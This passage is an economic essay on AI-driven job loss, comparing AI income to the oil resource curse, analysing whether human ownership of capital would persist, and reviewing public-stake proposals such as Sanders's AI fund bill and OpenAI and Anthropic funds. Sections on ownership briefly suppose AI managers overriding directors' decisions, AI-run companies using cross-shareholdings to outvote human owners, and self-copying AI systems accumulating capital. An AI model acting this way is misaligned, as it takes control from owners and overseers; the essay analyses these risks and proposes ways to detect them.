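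Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries and took over profits that foreign companies had kept. A separate study by Lall, which filled in missing data, supported their conclusion.

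If oil revenue protects autocrats, losing it should weaken them. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose production had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their scores on a 100-point democracy scale had risen by about 9 points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell, while protests increased and elections became more competitive, which fits the theory. These countries were still much less democratic than countries without oil.

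Smith and Waldner argue that the resource curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped new democracies survive elsewhere. Latin American oil producers, for example, mostly became democratic after the early 1980s.

Evidence about living standards is even more mixed. Most studies find that oil states do worse on health and education, but they usually compare these states with other countries of the same income. Eibl and Hertog point out that oil itself raises that income, so the studies end up comparing a formerly poor country with places that have been rich for generations. The few studies that avoid this problem find that resources improved health and education.

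For people in today's democracies, the more relevant question is whether resource income damages an existing democracy. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compares 12 countries with weighted averages of similar countries that had no oil shock. Most became less democratic than their comparison group after oil discoveries peaked, but those that were already highly democratic, such as India and Colombia, did not. That is encouraging, though neither country lives mainly on oil. Venezuela relied on oil much more heavily, and it was a democracy for decades before it became authoritarian.

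### The intelligence curse

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could put every government in the position of a rentier state. They say states and companies look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. If AI did the work, schools and hospitals would no longer pay for themselves through a more productive workforce. States would live on taxes from AI companies, and any state that taxed those companies heavily to support its people might fall behind its rivals.

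Drago and Laine expect the effect of AI to be worse than the resource curse. Oil runs out, which is why Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries and bring more people into work, but AI keeps improving. Oil states also need people to run the government and the army, and AI could do those jobs too. Drago and Laine think a country could escape this through institutions strong enough to share the income, as in Norway, or an economy that keeps people productive. They have little faith in concessions made under threat of revolt, as in Oman, because a government with AI surveillance and armed drones would have less to fear from a revolt and could take back whatever it had conceded.

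One commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, two of its main examples, differ in too many ways to prove that institutions caused their different outcomes. The comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea is better but supports only part of the argument. It confirms that autocrats with resource income may neglect their people, but also that they can choose to provide for people whose labour they don't need. The argument is strongest where rulers have lost the second reason for looking after people as well as the first.

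AI companies may also resemble oil states less than the analogy implies. An oilfield keeps most of its value if its owner does nothing, whereas an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of competitors. If competition pushed prices down, customers would get much of the benefit, leaving less rent for anyone to live on. But the owners of scarce chips, land and electricity might collect that rent instead.

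### How AI income would differ from oil

People probably have the most to lose if rulers no longer need their loyalty. Gulf rulers need citizens to staff the army and administration, and Andersen and colleagues describe oil governments spending heavily to keep their armed forces loyal. Rulers have to pay soldiers who could change sides and, to be safe, the soldiers' families and wider communities. They would not have to share oil money with AI systems that did the same work.

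AI income is also easier to move than oil income. Governments could nationalise oil in the 1970s because it lay under their own soil, but an AI company can run its models in another country and book its profits in a third.

However, Norway's withdrawals for 2026 equal only 12.6 percent of mainland output, according to the Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget*. Giving fully displaced people the income they would have had without AI would take 28 percent of output after ten years of very fast growth. That is more than twice Norway's share, though the economy would have more than doubled by then.

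Private ownership of AI could help or hurt democracy. A government that has to tax companies is less independent than one that owns the oil, and rival owners may limit each other's power. That fits Andersen and Ross's finding that oil did little harm to democracy in the period when private companies kept the profits. But those companies were mostly foreign, and AI companies could have far more influence over their home governments. Smith and Waldner describe a study of American states, where private companies own the oil and coal. It found that more oil and coal income was associated with lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor.

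### Checking a country before the money arrives

Norway and Alaska had elections and working courts before they had oil income, and both shared that income with nearly all residents. Oman had neither, and shared its oil income after its rulers feared losing power. How a country was governed before AI income became important is therefore the first thing to check when judging whether it will share that income. The V-Dem project publishes yearly democracy scores for countries. A high score is more reassuring if the country's governments have also left office peacefully after losing elections.

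Guyana was formally a democracy when ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015, but in 2020 its president took five months to accept defeat. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) attributes this to ethnic division and winner-take-all politics that long predate the oil. Someone could wrongly blame the oil by looking only at the dates, or miss how fragile Guyana's elections were by recording only that it held them.

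Dividing a fund by a country's whole population gives a misleading picture of what a payment is worth if most residents don't qualify, as in Qatar. Governments can easily narrow the group that qualifies, as the rules for newcomers, prisoners and naturalised citizens show. A single official can sometimes cut the payment too, as Alaska's governor did by veto, despite a formula that had worked for more than 30 years.

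Finally, Drago and Laine suggest watching whether the share of state revenue from corporate taxes approaches the share that oil supplies in rentier states, which they put at about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. The United States is far from that point, since taxes on labour still provide nearly three fifths of federal revenue.

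This measure could miss the change if governments replaced wage taxes with taxes on spending. If a state paid everyone $30,000 a year from AI profits and collected $6,000 of it back through sales tax, citizens would appear in the accounts to pay a large share of the state's revenue, but the state would only be getting its own money back. Subtracting the tax that people pay out of transfers would better show how much the government still depends on them.

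## Whether human ownership of capital would last

Optimists such as Barnett expect people to live on income from property once wages are gone. People own nearly all of today's companies, land and buildings, directly or through funds and governments. But this protects a displaced worker only if the worker owns enough capital and keeps it while the economy changes.

### Who owns the capital now

Most people own far too little to live on. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (David Beren, 2026) reports Federal Reserve figures for the second quarter of 2026. The top 1 percent's share is the highest since the series began in 1989. The next 9 percent of households held 36.4 percent, the next 40 percent held 28.8 percent, and the poorer half held 2.3 percent.

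The Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026) puts the poorer half's wealth at $4.28 trillion, or about $63,000 for each of some 68 million households. At a 5 percent return, $63,000 brings in about $3,100 a year. To receive $60,000 a year, a household would need $1.2 million, 19 times as much.

Much of that $63,000 is also in assets that may gain little from AI. About half is real estate, mostly people's own homes, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay on inequality after full automation. A home saves its owner rent but doesn't help make chips or run robots, so Trammell and Patel don't expect cheap houses to benefit much from AI. They do expect company shares to benefit, but the poorer half of households has few of those. It holds 1.1 percent of the total, roughly $10,000 per household, while the top 1 percent holds about 51 percent,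 according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). These figures exclude workplace retirement accounts, which the Fed counts separately.

Stock ownership is narrower than it looks from national totals. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that 33 percent of household wealth was in stocks at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, so Americans as a whole are gaining more than usual from the rise in AI shares. But according to figures in Osmonbekov's *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (2026), the richest 0.1 percent of households, worth $204 million each on average, own a quarter of all household-owned stocks and mutual funds.

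The poorer half of the world's adults owns 2 percent of wealth, about $6,500 each, and the richest 1 percent owns 37 percent, according to *Global Economic Inequality*, a chapter of the World Inequality Report 2026. A 5 percent return on $6,500 is $325 a year, while people in the poorer half by income each receive about $5,100 a year.

Changes in these shares are easy to misread. The poorer half of American households held 4.1 percent of wealth in 1992. Their share fell below 1 percent after the housing crash and has since partly recovered. Much of that recovery reflects house prices, so it is weak evidence that these households are gaining a stake in AI. The groups' membership also changes, so a rising share for the top 0.1 percent doesn't mean that the same families are pulling ahead. The Fed assumes that every group holds the same mix of stocks, as the economist Eric Zwick told Osmonbekov,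 so its data can't show who owns the AI companies.

### What happened to British landowners

Even people who own plenty of capital could fall behind. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares humanity with the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Landowners had most of the capital, controlled the political system and lived off other people's work. They were also in the best position to make the huge investments that factories and railways needed. Yet within 100 to 200 years the aristocracy had become minor or irrelevant.

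British history supports the comparison on power and relative wealth but much less on comfort. The economist Thomas Piketty, whose work on inequality Trammell and Patel revisit, estimates that British farmland was worth about four years of national income in 1700. It is now worth less than a tenth of one year's income, mainly because other wealth grew so much. But landowners became richer for most of the first century of industrialisation, as a growing population raised rents and some landowners invested in industry. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his mines to Manchester, and families with fields on the edge of London collected ground rents from the houses builders put there. In the 1870s about 7,000 people still owned roughly four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of the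 very richest people in Britain until about 1880.

The absolute losses came after that. Cheap grain from North America drove down farm rents from the late 1870s. Parliament introduced an estate duty in 1894 with a top rate of 8 percent, and had raised that rate to 40 percent by 1919. Many families sold land to their tenants, and the share of farmland in England and Wales farmed by its owners rose from about a tenth in 1914 to over a third in 1927. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that, as far as he understood, the aristocracy ended up "a little bit poorer in absolute terms". That fits the decades after 1880 better than the century before. Even then, many families kept a great deal. The writer Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30 percent of England.

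Landowners' political power lasted about as long as their fortunes. Lord Salisbury was still prime minister in 1902 while sitting in the House of Lords. The Lords lost their veto over most legislation in 1911, and most hereditary peers lost their seats in 1999. Counting from 1760, landowners remained a majority of the richest people for about 120 years and kept their veto for about 150.

Britain is a favourable case, because its landowners declined mostly through markets, taxes and elections, whereas Russian landowners lost everything to confiscation after 1917. We also can't use Britain to predict how fast human owners would fall behind AI, since its economy grew by only about 2 percent a year in the 19th century.

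### Why owners of old capital miss out on new capital

Millidge's first explanation is that the Industrial Revolution changed what counted as capital. Land had been a safe investment with well-known returns. Factories were riskier, but they earned far more and their owners could build more of them, so industrialists who started with little overtook people who owned whole counties. AI could likewise create forms of capital that hardly exist today, and owning most of the existing forms would not guarantee anyone a share of the new ones.

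Many landowners were not free to sell their land and buy factories. Families commonly used strict settlements, which gave each heir the income from an estate but not the right to sell it. Parliament did not give these heirs a general power to sell the land and reinvest the money until 1882. The settlements protected estates from reckless heirs, but they also kept fortunes in farmland until just after grain prices had begun to collapse. A trust that locked a family's wealth into today's companies could likewise keep the family from reinvesting before those companies lost value.

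Investors today can avoid guessing which companies will succeed by buying an index fund, which holds a small piece of every large listed company. Millidge doubts that anyone can own a share of everything this way. Index funds mostly contain companies that are already big, but much of the growth in a technological revolution goes to new ones. No fund can buy into every start-up, and successful start-ups have often needed little outside money, so their founders kept most of the gains.

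Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. Someone who owns a slice of every listed company has no direct stake in that capital. Trammell and Patel expect the private share to keep growing, because more and more of a company's value lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess, which makes small investors wary of paying full price. But owners of listed shares do hold some private capital indirectly, since listed companies such as Microsoft own stakes in private ones such as OpenAI. Building the most advanced AI also costs tens of billions of dollars, so the founders of AI companies have had to sell large stakes to investors, unlike the founders of a typical website.

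Millidge's next argument is about what he calls leakage. Suppose a landlord lets a field to a farmer for 100 a year. Both know what the field can grow, so the landlord can charge nearly everything the farmer earns beyond what he needs to live on. A manufacturer could make 1,000 a year from a factory on the same field, but the landlord doesn't know that, and other landlords have similar fields to let. The rent therefore stays near 100, and the manufacturer keeps most of the difference and uses it to build another factory. Millidge expects human investors to end up in the landlord's position, because AI agents would understand new ventures better than the people funding them and could keep and reinvest part of the gains.

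Humanity as a whole would lose out in this way only if AI systems could keep what they earn. The law doesn't currently let them own property, so any gains that an investor misses go to another person or company, such as the system's owner. Current shareholders could therefore lose out to the founders of new companies without the human share falling. But a company run by AI could keep its profits for decades instead of paying them out, and its human shareholders would then own money that they never received.

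### The arithmetic of dilution

Dilution is the fall in an owner's share of all wealth when new wealth grows faster than the owner's, even if the owner gets richer. If human wealth grows at a rate h each year and all wealth grows at a rate g, then:

**share after t years = starting share × ((1 + h) ÷ (1 + g))^t**

Suppose human wealth grows 7 percent a year while total wealth grows 10 percent. After 30 years, human wealth is 7.6 times what it was, but total wealth is 17.4 times what it was, so the human share has fallen to 44 percent of its starting level. The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates of human wealth, keeping total growth at 10 percent.

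| Growth of human wealth | Wealth after 30 years | Share kept after 30 years | Wealth after 60 years | Share kept after 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 13 times | 76% | 176 times | 58% |
| 7% | 7.6 times | 44% | 58 times | 19% |
| 3% | 2.4 times | 14% | 5.9 times | 2% |

Human owners' wealth could grow more slowly than an AI-run company's, even if no one cheated the owners or invested badly. If capital earns 10 percent and people spend 3 percent of their wealth each year, their wealth grows by about 7 percent. An AI-run company that spent nothing on consumption would grow at the full 10 percent.

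Spending is a much bigger problem for people with little capital. A household with $10 million that earned 10 percent a year could spend $300,000 a year, and its capital would still grow by at least 7 percent a year. A household with $63,000 that earned the same return and spent $30,000 a year would run out of money in the third year. The poorer half of displaced people with no other income would therefore lose their capital long before dilution mattered.

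Millidge makes a similar calculation in rounds. If 1 percent of value goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks by 1 percent each time and halves in about 69 rounds. How many years that takes depends heavily on how long a round lasts and what the 1 percent is a percentage of. If newcomers take 1 percent of all wealth every year, the owners' share halves in 69 years. If they take only 1 percent of each year's new wealth, and wealth grows 10 percent a year, halving takes about 760 years.

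Millidge thinks real leakage is far higher and existing owners probably get less than half of the value. If half of the new wealth from their capital went to newcomers, the owners' share of total wealth would halve in about 70 years at 2 percent annual growth and in about 15 years at 10 percent. This supports his claim that faster growth replaces old fortunes sooner. But he doesn't measure the leakage, and the newcomers in past revolutions were people, so the capital they gained stayed in human ownership.

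### Would capital matter less or more?

Other writers expect that AI would preserve the position of whoever was rich when it arrived, the opposite of what happened to the aristocracy.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2014 that the distribution of resources soon after machines can do the work of people might last a very long time. In a simple model of the economy, whoever controls today's resources also controls what those resources produce, so a person with 1 percent of everything could keep 1 percent for a very long time. History hasn't worked like that, Christiano argues, because the most valuable resource has been people. The rich can't own the next generation, who work for themselves and start rival companies. But someone could own machines that did the work of people, along with everything those machines made.

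Rudolf Laine, who later co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, made the related argument in 2024 that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent today. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX far outperformed it. Gifted people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care more about their own projects than about a salary. But anyone with enough computing power could run copies of the best AI researcher. Capital would then buy results directly, and people without it could not get ahead through brilliance or hard work.

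Trammell and Patel also explain why past fortunes didn't grow without limit. When rich people buy more machines, each extra machine is less useful because there are only so many workers to run them, so returns on capital fall and wages rise. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that supports this, finding that capital has not been an easy substitute for labour in the United States. If robots could do all the work, the number of workers would no longer be a limit. Extra capital would keep earning high returns, and wages would no longer rise as capital grew.

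Small differences in saving would then compound for generations. Suppose two families each have $1 million and earn 10 percent a year. One spends 2 percent of its wealth each year and the other 6 percent. The thriftier family has about three times as much as the other after 30 years, and about 44 times as much after 100. Rich families would probably also earn higher returns, because they can pay for better advice and invest in private companies.

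Inheritance would also become far more important. Today, young people with poor parents can catch up a little by saving from their wages. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents had, how much they spent, and how many children shared the rest. If one generation spent everything, its descendants would have nothing and no way to earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to use trusts that restrict what heirs can spend.

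All of this depends on labour no longer being a bottleneck. The claim that labour's share of income will go to zero is one of two that the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) sets out to address in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*. If people were still needed to make even a few important goods, the old correction would keep working, and more robots would raise the wages of the people making those goods.

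### What the disagreement turns on

These writers disagree less than they seem to about an ordinary shareholder. They differ mainly on who would take the newcomers' place.

In the Industrial Revolution, landowners' share of wealth fell as people they didn't own founded companies and made new fortunes. If AI systems do the work of founding companies but remain property, as Trammell and Patel envision, the systems' owners collect the profits, and new fortunes stop displacing old ones. If AI systems can own property, or control it in practice, humanity's share of wealth falls as the landowners' did. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* raises this objection in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, predicting that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero.

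Trammell and Patel argue that nearly everything eventually belongs to whoever saves the most and invests for long-run growth. People need to eat and like to spend, while an AI system might reinvest everything it earned. If the law let AI systems own capital, Trammell and Patel's reasoning would therefore lead to Millidge's conclusion. Christiano also noted that influence might shift to machines with values very different from ours.

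AI systems may or may not become independent enough to acquire capital for themselves. Millidge sees little economic reason to build systems that act for themselves instead of for a customer. He thinks independent systems are more likely to result from mistakes, from hostile people, or from companies giving their systems a little more freedom each year. He proposes preventing populations of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. This would stop people's share of capital from passing to AI, but it would not stop that share from becoming concentrated among fewer people.

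Access to private companies matters mainly because it affects how concentrated ownership becomes. If the best new firms stayed private, ordinary investors would fall behind large ones even if humans owned all the capital. Trammell and Patel think AI could help by making companies easier to value and small savings easier to pool. But they doubt the gap in returns would disappear, and in a very unequal world, companies would have less reason to list their shares because small investors would have so little to offer. Widening ownership before displacement would give more people some capital to start with, but they would face the same gap in returns.

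### Living well without being in charge

Millidge expects most people to live better than they do now while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero, much as in the 7 percent example.

Even people's comfort depends partly on their share of total wealth, because land stays scarce. If land prices rose in line with total wealth, they would be 17.4 times higher after 30 years, and people who had become 7.6 times richer could afford only 44 percent as much land as before. Duvenaud told Wiblin that a long and pleasant period might pass before competition with machines for such resources became serious.

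People could lose control of their capital before they lose the wealth. Shareholders legally own a company, but its managers know far more about it and care far more about any one decision. If a bad decision costs a company 1 percent of its value, someone with $10,000 of its shares loses $100, which isn't worth weeks of investigation. Shareholders who do investigate may still be outvoted. Outside shareholders own most of Meta, but Mark Zuckerberg's special shares carry most of the votes. Millidge expects these problems to get worse when the managers are AI systems that work faster than shareholders and understand the business better.

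Duvenaud compares the owners of such an economy to a "useless head of state", like kings who once had absolute power and now perform ceremonies. He isn't sure that anyone would still respect the property rights of people who neither produced nor decided anything, though he grants that keeping them might cost very little.

Reliable AI could also strengthen owners' position. Human managers have their own careers and finances to protect. If AI managers pursued only the shareholders' goals and reported to them truthfully, shareholders would have more control than ever before. Landowners might have kept their position during industrialization if a fixed share of all industrialists and workers had been devoted to making landowners richer. So whether ownership brings control depends heavily on whether AI systems do what their owners intend, and the methods for ensuring this are still imperfect.

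Official records would be slow to show that owners had lost control, because the same names would stay on the share register. It helps to also look at what owners can actually do.

Human owners should be able to get money out of their companies. A company that reports large profits for many years but never pays dividends or buys back shares may not be run for their benefit. Fast-growing companies often hold on to profits for good reasons, so a stronger warning sign is a refusal to pay after most shareholders have voted for a payout. Being able to sell shares is a weaker test, because the buyer takes on the same problem.

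Owners should also be able to change a decision. One measure of this is how often human directors reject an AI system's recommendations, and what happens when they do. Boards also approve most of what human managers propose, so a high approval rate proves little unless it is compared with the rate before AI ran the company. It would be more worrying if the company carried out a plan its directors had rejected, or if they could not replace the AI manager because no person or rival system understood the business well enough to take over.

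Finally, ownership statistics should trace shares back to living people. Suppose AI systems run two companies, and each company owns 60 percent of the other. People own the remaining 40 percent of each. Because every share not held by the other company has a human owner, a national survey could record both companies as fully owned by people. But the AI systems running each company control 60 percent of the votes in the other, so the human shareholders can't outvote them.

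## Giving everyone a stake before displacement

Most people own too little capital to live on, so several politicians and AI companies want to give everyone some before wages disappear. A public stake is shares or other capital that a state or fund holds for all citizens. Universal basic capital instead gives each person an equal amount of capital to own, much as universal basic income gives each person an equal payment.

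### Shares now or taxes later

As machines do more of the work, wealth will mostly go to those who "own the robots", according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. A government might find it easier to give the public a share early than to tax the owners afterwards. Suppose a public fund receives 5 percent of a company worth $1 trillion, or $50 billion in shares. If the company grows tenfold, the fund has $500 billion without another law being passed. A government that waited would have to take the $500 billion from owners with ten times as much money to resist with, when workers might no longer be able to strike.

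Shares would also give the public a claim on companies that pay little profit tax while they are building data centres. But these advantages mostly depend on getting the shares for free. A government that buys at the market price pays for the growth that investors already expect, so it gets a windfall only if AI companies do better than that. A government that wants only money could instead raise the corporate tax rate, which at 21 percent already gives it something like a stake, about a fifth of taxable profits.

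### Choices in designing a stake

Someone has to bear the cost of giving everyone shares. If a company with 100 shares issues another 100 to a public fund, its existing shareholders lose half their claim on its profits, though the company pays no cash. If the government buys the shares, taxpayers pay for them.

The next choice is whether a state fund or individuals should hold the stake. A state fund keeps it together but leaves people dependent on politicians for their payments. Individual accounts give each person property, but as with a buyout in shares, the scheme must either let people sell too early or lock up money they may need.

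A stake also doesn't necessarily come with a say in how the company is run. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote through a single share that has no claim on profits, while Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of the stock, in a class without general voting rights. A public fund with shares like Amazon's and Google's would receive money but have little influence.

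Payouts can depend on the dividends companies choose to pay, on a fixed percentage of the fund's value, or on what a legislature decides each year.

### Sanders's bill

The most ambitious plan is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026. Any company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales would have to issue enough new shares for a federal fund to own half of it. The bill covers data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics as well as AI models. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days.

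The bill protects the fund from dilution. Whenever a company issued more shares, to investors or to its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose the fund and private owners have 100 shares each and the company sells 10 to a new investor. The fund gets 10 more and keeps its 50 percent, while the original private owners fall to 45.5 percent. Without the matching shares they would fall only to 47.6 percent, so the rule would make it more expensive for AI companies to raise money.

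A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and elect as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with the Senate's approval, and no more than four could belong to one party. The directors could put workers' welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit. But half the shares might not give the fund half the board seats. At Anthropic, for instance, a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

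Sen. Bernie Sanders' bill for an AI sovereign wealth fund would authorise Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, on direct payments or on things like health care and housing. His office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000, but the bill doesn't guarantee this. Congress would still have to vote for the money, and it could choose to send no cheques.

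### What the AI companies have offered

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund on 6 April 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Policymakers and AI companies would work out together how to provide the initial money, according to passages quoted by Futurism. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "early and exploratory".

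In July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed giving 5 percent of the company to a US fund, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026). It is unclear how firm the offer was. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) cites a later report that Altman had privately denied any such plan. President Trump has taken government stakes in companies such as Intel, and said "I might" when asked in October about doing the same with AI companies.

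A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $62 billion at the company's latest target valuation of $1.25 trillion, given in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). An annual payout of 5 percent of that value would come to about $9 per American.

Anthropic has made a more definite commitment, but to a fund of its own. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) promises the fund 5 percent of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might donate to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, and Anthropic gives AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem the fund could address.

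The public would own none of this stake, because the fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic. The stake probably wouldn't carry votes either, since American companies generally can't vote their own shares through a subsidiary. How much the fund could grow depends on how Anthropic counts each 50 percent rise in its value. After a tenfold rise, the fund could reach 15 percent if each step started from the previous one (five steps), or 41 percent if each step were half of the original value (18 steps). The board could also decide to add nothing.

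Anthropic went public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so 5 percent of the company was worth $75 billion. The founders have separately pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

### Individual accounts and a British fund

Trump Accounts are the only one of these schemes that is already law. Under a 2025 act, the US government puts $1,000 in the stock market for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. The child generally can't withdraw it before turning 18. At a 7 percent annual return, it would be worth about $3,400 by then, and a 5 percent annual payout would be $170. The grant also excludes today's workers.

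In *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, Cannon (2026) proposes an adult version invested in an index of technology shares. Giving every adult $1,000 would cost about $270 billion, or $190 billion if households with more than $500,000 were excluded. People could cash out their gains perhaps every couple of years. Cannon, a technology investor, suggests that AI companies' founders and investors could pay for a pilot.

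Cannon points out that $1,000 invested in the Nasdaq-100 index a decade ago would have gained $5,727, a return of 21 percent a year. At 7 percent a year the gain would be $967. Cannon accepts that even the larger sum wouldn't replace a lost job and sees it as money for retraining or starting a business.

In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help to create private value. The public would get this stake in exchange for something AI companies need, and electricity is the clearest example. Byrne says that firms such as Microsoft have been offered grid connections as late as 2033, so an earlier connection would be worth a lot to them. This gives the public bargaining power, but a stake in a British data centre would not give it a share in the foreign company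 whose AI runs there.

| Scheme | Who gives up value | Who holds the stake | How people would benefit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | AI companies' shareholders | Federal fund | Payments or services, if Congress votes for them | Not law; lapses when this Congress ends in January |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Still open; reports suggest donated shares | Public fund | Possibly direct payments | Proposal |
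| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic's shareholders | A company Anthropic owns | Gifts or payments that Anthropic chooses | Announced, subject to stockholders' approval |
| Trump Accounts | Taxpayers | Each child | Savings available from age 18 | Law |
| Innovation Accounts | Donors or taxpayers | Each adult | Gains they can cash out | Proposal |
| Byrne's fund | Companies that use public assets | UK public fund | A national dividend | Proposal |

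Roll Call (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it in the next one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported in late October that the recipients and governance of Anthropic's fund were undecided.

### How far AI companies would have to grow

Five percent of the fund's $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, or $1,029 for each of about 340 million US residents. To pay every resident what the median full-time worker earns, roughly $60,000 a year, the fund would have to be 58 times as large, or $408 trillion. Since it would own only half of each AI company, the companies together would have to be worth about $816 trillion, more than four times the current wealth of all American households.

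The required growth depends heavily on who gets the money.

| Recipients | Payment each per year | Rise in AI company values needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every resident | $15,000 | 15-fold |
| Every resident | $60,000 | 58-fold |
| Every adult (270 million) | $60,000 | 46-fold |
| Everyone who works today (160 million) | $60,000 | 27-fold |
| A tenth of those workers | $60,000 | 2.7-fold |

A fund could therefore support a displaced minority long before it could support everyone. At today's valuations, it could pay $60,000 a year to 5.8 million people.

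Paying dividends slows the growth of a company's value, because the company can't reinvest that money. If AI companies earned shareholders 15 percent a year and paid out 5 percent, their value would grow by about 10 percent a year and take 43 years to rise 58-fold. With a 25 percent return and the same payout, it would still take 22 years. The $60,000 is also today's wage, and if wages would have grown 2 percent a year without AI, they would have more than doubled in 43 years.

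The companies' ability to pay is also limited. A 58-fold rise in payouts would mean paying all their shareholders about $41 trillion a year, more than current US output. So the fund could replace everyone's wages only in a much larger economy, which is also when ordinary taxes would raise the most.

Even the first $1,000 might be hard to deliver. Cameron points out that 5 percent is about ten times the rate at which technology companies usually pay dividends. At the usual rate, each resident would get about $100. To give the fund $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total, because private shareholders would receive the same amount per share. That would leave less for research and data centres.

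The fund could sell shares instead, though under the bill payouts must not require this. Selling 5 percent of its holding every year would reduce the public's stake from 50 to 30 percent in a decade. Cameron concludes that the government can use its shares to influence companies or to pay people, but can't do both for long. This conclusion is too strong for companies that eventually mature and pay large dividends, but the conflict is serious while they are still growing fast.

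### Who would bear the losses in a crash

Futurism objects that OpenAI's plan would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. Share prices can change quickly. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and $88.91 on the second, which cut the value of a 5 percent stake by about $7.5 billion.

Sanders's office replies that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. That is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. But if AI companies lost half their value, the yearly payment would fall from $1,029 to $515, which would hurt people who relied on it. The bill would average the fund's value over only a year, which would do little to smooth payments during a long slump. It also forbids using the fund to rescue AI companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money, and voters who depended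 on the dividend might want it to.

The risk is greater when the government buys shares at the market price. If it spent $270 billion on Innovation Accounts just before a crash, the shares would soon be worth far less than taxpayers paid for them. Spreading the purchases over several years and many industries would reduce this risk, but a broader fund would gain less if AI companies took most of the economy's income.

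### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owns half of the AI industry loses money when its own rules reduce profits. If a safety law cut the value of AI companies by 10 percent, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion and each resident's payment would fall by about $100 a year. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that a public stake appeals to the companies partly because it might protect them from regulation and competition.

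Critics on the right worry about nearly the opposite, that the state would interfere too much. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* stresses how much power a few commissioners would have. Sanders does want the public to be able to slow AI down, and investors who expected that would pay less for the shares. If the shares lost 30 percent of their value, the first payment would be about $720.

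Governments already regulate companies whose profits they tax, but a 50 percent stake would give them a much stronger financial interest in those profits. One remedy is for the fund to hold non-voting shares and leave regulation to a separate agency. This would limit interference, but it would not preserve people's influence once their work was no longer needed, and preserving that influence is a large part of the case for giving them shares instead of benefits.

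A common owner might also prefer that AI companies compete less, since price wars reduce profits for all of them. The Sanders bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors. This ban might be hard to enforce, because the commission would appoint directors to every company's board.

### Missing the companies that win later

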